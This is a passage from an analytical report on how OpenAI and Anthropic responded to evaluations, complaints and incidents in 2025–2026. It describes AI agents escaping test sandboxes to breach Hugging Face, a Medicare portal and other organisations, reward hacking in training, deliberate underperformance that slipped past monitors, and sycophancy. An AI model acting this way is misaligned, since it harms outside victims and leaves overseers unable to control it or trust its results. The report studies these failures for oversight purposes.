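It is harder to say how much of the delay the cyber result caused, because OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's 18 August post gave both the result and the breach as reasons for slowing down, and reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 1 September the company described that pause as a response to the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) gives the same account. The breach therefore looks like the main trigger for the pause.

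At least one later step can be credited to the internal evaluation. OpenAI already required monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol used tools in training or testing. After concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical capabilities, it extended this requirement to every other use of Astra with tools. The decision-makers already knew the evaluation's result, and the existing rule would not have covered those other uses.

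The tests also seem to have contributed to the release delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that Astra might reach the critical level. Even so, Astra came out 27 days after the 7 August announcement. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

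OpenAI released Astra with restrictions, which is a less drastic response than withholding a model. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders use demonstration attacks to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Astra completed 92% of requests to write one with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it.

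OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards will block some legitimate security work and may interrupt tasks unrelated to security. It estimates that monitoring in its research environment adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A company that accepts these drawbacks is probably not just trying to look cautious, although its customers bear some of them.

Anthropic also released one model in two forms on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. A developer with this option can act on a worrying test result and still sell the model.

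### How a threshold creates a duty to act

The Astra result had such quick consequences partly because OpenAI had decided in advance how to respond to results like it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written policy on severe risks, sets two levels of dangerous capability. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

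A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and write working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, so moving Astra up a level created duties that applied immediately inside the company.

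OpenAI also acted before it was sure the Critical level applied. On 7 August it had concluded only that it could not rule that level out, and it did not confirm the rating until 1 September. If the threshold had required proof first, staff could have continued with weaker protections for more than three weeks.

Astra's loss of monitorability had no such consequence. OpenAI writes that it will not accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra came to it. The lack of a published limit only partly explains the difference. OpenAI also knew how to restrict access to cyber features but did not know how to restore monitorability. The GPT-4o testers whom OpenAI overruled in 2025 were in an even weaker position, because they could report only an impression and there was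 no rule for how OpenAI should respond to it.

A written threshold still leaves room for judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, and senior leadership can approve or reject those recommendations. A board committee provides oversight. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and the company decides what is sufficient.

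Anthropic's process has drawn a similar criticism. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card for an earlier model, the blogger thezvi complains that after the internal reviews, the chief executive "decides whatever he wants". In the second part, he argues that this process "is breaking down" and may not give the right answer for a later model, though he agreed with the decision to release Opus 4.6 under Anthropic's chosen safeguards. He worries that a process can produce a good decision because the people involved judged well, then fail when they judge badly.

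Developers can also change the tests behind a threshold or how they score them. OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model could help a novice with known biological or chemical threats. Astra scored above the warning level on three of them, but on one of those three only after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three because recent models may score too high for the tests to be informative. Astra would then be above the warning level on one of the two remaining tests.

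For the more severe biological level, OpenAI introduced three new tests and retired two old ones. It based the new tests' warning levels on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI says these levels are difficult to set, and it expects to change both the levels and the methods. Astra stayed below the Critical warning level on all three new tests and on one older test that OpenAI kept.

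Replacing a bad test is often the right decision. In the retired protein-binding test, some versions of the model guessed how many answers were correct from a label the testers had left visible. OpenAI also writes that it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra, so it is less likely to have changed the tests to get a convenient result. But a company that can choose a new test and its passing score can weaken a duty without changing the policy's text. Outsiders can check for this only if the company publishes old and new results side by side, as OpenAI did for the retired biology tests.

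A company can also rewrite the policy, whether to add duties or remove them. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework because the current one did not go far enough for the models it expected to build. It planned to add duties covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

All of this assumes that a test reveals what a model can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the first stage of the company's monitoring system caught almost none of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to do this in secret. If a future model did so without being told to, it could stay below the threshold at which the company must act.

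### Findings that led to nothing

A list of changes can't show how often internal findings lead to changes. For that, one would need to know

$$\text{rate of action} = \frac{\text{findings that led to a change}}{\text{all findings}}$$

System cards disclose some of the findings that led to a fix and an unknown share of all findings, so readers can't calculate how often a finding leads to a change. Repairing 19 jailbreaks would mean OpenAI's process works well if its red-teamers had reported 20, but badly if they had reported 2,000. In either case, the system card would contain the same sentence about having found additional jailbreaks and put defences in place.

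Companies sometimes acknowledge that they are withholding results. In *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, a reader complains that Anthropic's 150-page card mentions several tests from which the company learned a lot but omits their results. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards is a public summary of a longer internal report. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full description of a jailbreak would help people use it, but it would also hide a finding that the company had ignored because a repair was expensive.

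Figures about red-teaming effort don't show what a company did with the results. OpenAI, for example, estimates that one part of its automated red-teaming of Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a powerful AI chip, which shows only that it searched hard. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but argue that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater".

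In OpenAI's defence, the Astra card contains a good deal that makes the company look bad. Without it, outsiders might not have known that Astra could evade some monitors. Transformer, which covers AI, used the card to argue that researchers can't understand or confidently control the model. Another LessWrong writer used the card's figures in *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* to question whether Astra behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested, but had to estimate one rate that OpenAI had not published.

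Detailed cards also let readers examine the methods. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises Anthropic's candour about the limits of its tests and identifies others. One is that the models grading Claude's behaviour come largely from the same family as Claude, so they may share its blind spots. The paper argues that some of the card's conclusions are too confident, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

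There is less evidence that such criticism leads to repairs. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its card to explain that a lack of observed failures does not prove a model reliable. It also removed a chart that compared how often models reasoned about being graded or monitored. OpenAI did not state in its change log whether critics prompted this, and the revision changed the description of Astra, not the model. Candour may even hurt the company, because a developer that had never measured monitorability, or had kept the results to itself, would have given its critics less to criticise.

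## When do user complaints and real-world incidents lead to a change?

Some of the safeguards around GPT-6 Astra exist because OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A company mainly learns of faults that its own checks missed from ratings it collects from large numbers of users, complaints from individuals, findings published by researchers or journalists, and incidents with an identifiable victim. The table gives the dates for four cases from 2025 and 2026.

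| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | When the company knew | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies to people in mental distress | By spring 2025 | Users, relatives and journalists | By 4 August 2025, when OpenAI acknowledged the fault | Parental controls after 8 weeks, a retrained default model after 60 days |
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | July 2026 | Hugging Face, after OpenAI staff had passed over earlier signs | 20 July | Some work with models stopped at once; a two-week training pause followed |
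| Claude models breach outside organisations | From January 2026 | Anthropic, in a search of old test records | 24 July for three incidents, August for a fourth | Cyber tests stopped on 23 July; new monitoring and rules by 31 August |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a search of old records | By 12 August | Notice to the agency on 10 September; a promise of faster notice on 6 October |

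### Why ratings miss rare harm

Ratings work best for faults that many users meet and dislike, and serious harms are often neither common nor disliked. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If users rate those exchanges as often as any others, the number that turn up among *n* ratings is about

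$$n \times 0.0001$$

If one rating in 10,000 comes from a conversation in which the model agrees with a user's delusion, a product that collects 1,000 ratings a day would get one such rating every ten days. Even if the user clicked thumbs down, nobody would notice it among the normal variation in ratings. The user may well click thumbs up, because the model agreed with them.

A written complaint can describe such a case in full, but staff have to find it among the others and decide whether it is typical. Journalists do some of that work by collecting several cases and checking them before publishing. A victim can also sue, call the police or talk to the press, which makes the problem much harder for a company to put off.

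### ChatGPT and people in distress

By the spring of 2025, people were posting on Reddit about relatives whose delusions ChatGPT seemed to encourage, and in June the *New York Times* described several such cases. OpenAI had already withdrawn a GPT-4o update for sycophancy, so it knew the model could agree with people when it shouldn't. On 4 August, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

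On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company conceded the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and described a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September and a retrained default model on 3 October.

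Judging by the dates, the lawsuit probably led to only some of these changes. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company was already working on better tests for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. The earlier complaints and press reports, or something OpenAI saw in its own data, therefore probably prompted the retraining. The lawsuit is a more plausible trigger for the parental controls, since the victim was a minor and OpenAI set a deadline for them within a week of the lawsuit. But OpenAI wrote in September that this work was already under way, so the lawsuit may only have brought it forward.

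In October OpenAI published estimates of how many people were affected. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that comes to 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap.

Small detection errors can distort estimates like these because the conditions are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of people who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 of whom show signs, it would correctly flag 693 but also flag nearly 10,000 others. Only about 6% of its flags would be right, and a slightly different false-alarm rate would greatly change the number of people flagged. OpenAI warns that its figures may change significantly as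 its methods improve.

The company also measured how much the new model had improved. The first two columns of results compare it with the 15 August version of GPT-5, and the last column shows how clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Fall in poor responses in real use | Good responses on OpenAI's automated test | Fall in poor responses, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
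| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | From 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | From 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | From 50% to 97% | 42% |

The measured improvement depends heavily on how responses are graded. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, poor responses fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. Part of the gap may come from the different starting models, and the conversations may have differed too. But the automated test also grades answers against the same guidelines OpenAI used to train the model, which would tend to produce a high score. The clinicians' figures are also imprecise, since they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

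OpenAI evaluated its own fix. It defined a good response, chose the difficult conversations to test, recruited the more than 170 clinicians who helped with the work, and reported the results. The figures make it likely that ChatGPT's answers improved by OpenAI's definition, but they don't measure whether people in distress fared better afterwards, which would be much harder to find out.

The longest-lasting change may be to OpenAI's routine tests. The company already tested new models for their handling of suicide and self-harm, and it added tests for emotional reliance and for other mental health emergencies to the standard set for future releases. Complaints helped create an internal evaluation here, as they did when users reported factual errors.

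OpenAI returned to the problem of long conversations in 2026, when it described "safety summaries" meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far, the summaries cover self-harm and harm to others. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with the summaries and without them. This suggests that the summaries did not make everyday answers worse, but it also means that OpenAI could not have learned from user preferences in ordinary chats that the summaries were missing.

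### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI had evidence of problems weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May 2026 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on the company's network, and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the same board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

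In July, during a test of how well they could exploit security flaws, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, trying to do well on the test. Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible.

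OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day but did not realise that its own agents were responsible. Willison dates OpenAI's discovery of their role to 20 July in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials while investigating its own network and asked the company to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day.

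People at OpenAI received the May and June warnings, but the company made its large changes only in July, after Hugging Face had been harmed and had said so publicly. Publicity can't fully explain the difference, because the July events were far more serious than a message board. OpenAI's security team had also begun its own investigation by 19 July, so the company might have stopped the work even if Hugging Face had said nothing. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

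Once the company understood what had happened, it quickly stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could safely resume. It also deactivated the research model and removed its own researchers' access to it.

The slowdown went beyond the two-week training pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller training and tests continued. OpenAI writes that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

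The investigation also found a cause in training that a pause could not fix. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and they were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program instead broke into the place where the original was kept, copied it and got full credit. Isolating the training environment more strongly would contain such a model, but the company also has to stop rewarding the behaviour.

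OpenAI then built a test based on the breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from the same evaluation, along with a tempting way to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried the attack in 56% of tests. OpenAI reports that Astra never did. This result is encouraging, though the environment was simulated.

### Anthropic searches its own records

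OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July led Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations for the same problem, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations that day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment had left the connection open, and Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

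Anthropic informed its testing partner and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, and it published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, so no complaint was coming from them. Anthropic's own monitoring had also found nothing since April, when the earliest of the three incidents took place.

This is about the strongest evidence available that a signal triggered a change. The signal came first, the decision-makers say they acted on it, and there is no obvious sign that they would otherwise have looked that month. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, was harsher in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, writing that nothing in the company's account suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be an overstatement, since Anthropic did check samples of test transcripts and might eventually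 have found an incident that way.

Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones. In August, while gathering transcripts for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad.

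Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic had paused cyber tests by outside partners and, more briefly, its own. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold. A new classifier now monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

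The company also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation. Testers were also asked to check that the task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its target tends to look for another one. The company asked them to instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because the instruction still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open.

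An outside report also contributed to these changes. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access. Anthropic cites this incident alongside its own as background to the August changes, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

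The same post describes other repairs that Anthropic's own monitoring prompted, months before anyone had heard of the breaches. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model because it saw signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Counting these repairs as responses to the incidents would get their triggers wrong, which is a small example of disclosure bias.

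Anthropic's view of the fault also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In a later, more thorough assessment, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to explain away good evidence that the systems were real. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the environment would have prevented the break-ins but left that tendency in the model.

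The damage an incident does is a poor guide to how serious the underlying fault is. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 did the worst damage when it got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. But Anthropic is most worried about an incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, so the company added tests modelled on the incidents. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, but it suspects changes to its training explain the improvement. It expects its tests still have other gaps.

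### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was the slowest. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company found the breach during a review that followed the Hugging Face incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released by the Australian government, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August.

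OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after the company knew about it. OpenAI first failed to detect the breach, then either decided to delay telling the agency or failed to make a decision. On 28 July it had already written that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly.

The message then went to an email address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency saw it until the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard about it nine days after it was sent. OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might not have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

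At the inquiry on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice to anyone affected by a breach, a review of agents' activity back to November 2025 and more monitoring of new models in training. OpenAI had known about the breach for eight weeks by then, but the Prime Minister had announced it only in the previous two weeks, when he said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. I think the public reaction is the more likely trigger for the promise of faster notice, but the extra monitoring could just as easily have been a response to the Hugging Face breach.

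### How to make a report usable

Most users who spot a fault don't have the backing of a parliament or a lawyer, so their reports need to be good enough for an engineer to act on. Companies often ask the public to look for faults but struggle to get anything useful from the results. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system to help make such reports more useful.

Researchers first watched 11 people test an image generator for harmful biases and interviewed seven practitioners who had already involved users in testing. One user asked for a picture of an African man and his car, suspected a bias in the result, and then tried the same request with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. A single odd picture could be chance, but a developer can repeat and investigate a comparison between nearly identical requests. All 11 users found it helpful to see results side by side.

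People also found more problems when they drew on their own lives, such as places where they had lived or hobbies they knew well. Most did not think of doing so until the researchers suggested it. Such knowledge is the main reason to ask users, because a company's staff can't spot wrong details about every town and trade.

WeAudit lets users compare images, see what others have found, discuss it, and write a structured report on what they saw and why it could do harm. In the main study, 45 users spent three weeks testing Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. The researchers then showed the results to ten practitioners, who found the reports useful and could imagine fitting the system into their work.

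The study did not check whether any company repaired a model in response to the reports, and practitioners who agree to be interviewed about user testing probably think well of it already. The method also suits images unusually well, since a person can compare two pictures at a glance. Comparing two long conversations, or two days of an agent's work, would take far more effort.

Outside researchers may know exactly how to demonstrate a flaw but not whom to tell, or whether the company will sue them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a remedy borrowed largely from software security. Researchers would fill in a standard report so that the developer's staff could reproduce the flaw and judge how urgent it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and legally protect researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would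 send each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since the same flaw can exist in several companies' products.

Hugging Face would have gained little from such a scheme, because it noticed the attack itself and only needed to know whose agents were responsible. The scheme fits the Medicare case better, because OpenAI had a report that the victim lacked, and its warning about a breach of a national health service waited in a general inbox. A known contact for AI incidents could have saved a day or two after the email arrived, but not the month OpenAI took to send it. The scheme is also poorly suited to ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users, which builds up over weeks of private conversation and is hard for a researcher to reproduce.

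### Harms that nobody reports

Better reporting forms help only if somebody notices the harm and wants to report it. None of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed that a model had been in its systems. A person in a mental health crisis may not see that a chatbot is making it worse, and may be less inclined than most people to write to customer support. In either case, a company that waits for complaints may hear nothing and assume that nothing is wrong.

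Users can also object to a safety fix. In late September 2025, OpenAI began switching emotional conversations from GPT-4o to a more careful model, one message at a time. Users objected so strongly that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, published an explanation, which the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced. Some of the anger was reasonable, since people had chosen one model and were getting answers from another. But a company that followed complaints alone would have had a reason to undo the change. Emotional reliance is especially hard to judge from complaints, because the people most attached to ChatGPT are probably the ones who like it best.

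The attention a harm receives also depends on who suffers it. OpenAI found no exposed patient records in the Medicare breach, but the breach still led to a government task force and an apology in parliament because nearly every Australian knows what Medicare is. The company whose live data Claude extracted remains unnamed, so its customers cannot know that they may have reason to complain.

Searching old records avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or caring at the time. It found the Medicare breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents. But both companies began to search on that scale only after Hugging Face caught an intruder, and Anthropic's first search missed the oldest case.

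## What happens when the signals disagree?

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o that had scored well in tests and pleased trial users, although some of the company's expert testers disliked it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Most of what outsiders know about the decision to launch comes from the post-mortem that OpenAI published on 2 May, and a company has reasons to make its own mistake look understandable. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) offers a partial check, since it draws on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

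### How user ratings helped cause the fault

OpenAI updates a ChatGPT model by training it further. The model first learns from examples of ideal answers. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes answers to prompts, and several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. This training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI chooses how much weight each signal gets.

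The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w*, the total reward is

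$$R = (1-w)\times\text{main score} + w\times\text{rating score}$$

The candid answer gets the higher reward as long as the weight *w* is below one third. When *w* is 0.4, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering answer gets 0.72, so training favours flattery, even though the main signal still rates the candid answer higher by the same margin.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the clicks, and that GPT-4o could too easily learn to get high scores from it. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This is true of every thumbs-up, and a user who has just described a business plan, for example, is a poor judge of whether the answer praises it too much.

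The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company now thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the failed update blamed the weight given to conversations that users had liked.

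### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees told the *New York Times* that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, also generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour.

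None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not made their work part of the launch process. The gap was odd because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to prolong conversations, and that three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside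 the formal testing. But they differ on how much evidence the decision-makers had, and OpenAI's vaguer version makes its decision easier to excuse.

OpenAI had also heard from users in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few colleagues to look into it. Neither account says that OpenAI considered the emails when it decided on the April launch.

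OpenAI launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the company had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then counted those clicks, among other measures, in the A/B test. Either flattery or real improvement would produce a good result on such a test.

### Four days in April

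The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use, including user feedback, that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

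Users' ratings helped cause the fault and counted in favour of the launch, while their complaints helped expose it. This is probably because users rate one answer at a time, and a single compliment is pleasant. A person who has received ten compliments in a day, or has seen other people's screenshots, can tell that the model praises everyone.

The complaints most plausibly triggered the withdrawal, though OpenAI also mentions "internal signals" that it does not describe. The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, which would include the late-March version that OpenAI restored. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and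 coding.

### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test can miss a common fault if it measures the wrong thing. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a study in *Science* of 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In personal dilemmas, the models took the user's side 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. If users like a fault, adding more users to a test of their preferences will only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

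OpenAI could have used the same trial to look for sycophancy directly, but in April it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Engadget reported that OpenAI first attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few months later, during early A/B tests of GPT-5, OpenAI took a random sample of the model's answers and estimated how many were sycophantic.

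A rare harm needs large groups as well as the right measurement. Suppose an update doubles some harm from 5 to 10 in every 10,000 conversations. Researchers commonly design a trial with a 5% significance level, meaning that two equally safe versions would cause a false alarm one time in 20. They also commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real doubling four times out of five. If the two rates are *p*₁ = 0.0005 and *p*₂ = 0.001, each group needs about

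$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.0014988}{0.00000025} \approx 47{,}000$$

conversations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. In groups of this size, the old version would produce about 24 harmful conversations and the new one about 47.

ChatGPT has enough users to supply 47,000 conversations easily, but someone also has to label them correctly. False alarms can far outnumber the rare harmful cases, as they can in estimates of user distress. If a detector caught every harmful conversation but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the trial would need about 680,000 conversations in each group.

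Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats every conversation as independent, but ten conversations with one person give less information than ten with different people. No matter how many users take part, a short trial will also miss a harm that takes weeks to develop, as delusions did for some ChatGPT users.

### What became of OpenAI's promises

OpenAI agreed to let testers' impressions block a launch, even when an A/B test looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process. It said it would check more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

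The promised sycophancy test appeared quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes how the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

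The A/B figures are more convincing than the offline score, because OpenAI had trained the model on a score similar to the offline one. The A/B figures come from real conversations, which are a harder test, though OpenAI still decided what counted as sycophantic. Two outside studies mentioned in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* also found improvement. One found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the non-profit Transluce, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

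OpenAI has since become less consistent about publishing sycophancy figures. The safety section of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has no sycophancy score. Four weeks after that model's release, an OpenAI research lead announced that a new version was less sycophantic, but Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes no figure from her. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's updated models, has no section on sycophancy. The company may still measure it privately.

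Both 2026 cards instead report tests in which a simulated user holds a long, difficult conversation with the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. The conversation adapts to the model's answers, and a grader checks every answer. These tests cover some of the worst effects of sycophancy and can reveal faults that build up over many messages. But a model could pass them all and still heap praise on people's bad business plans.

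OpenAI has largely kept its promise to announce small changes. In February 2026 it announced an update to ChatGPT's tone that Altman described as "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). It has been less consistent about stating limitations in those announcements. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes more focused answers, fewer factual errors and a greater readiness to correct the user. It doesn't mention that the new model did worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test, a result reported in the linked system card.

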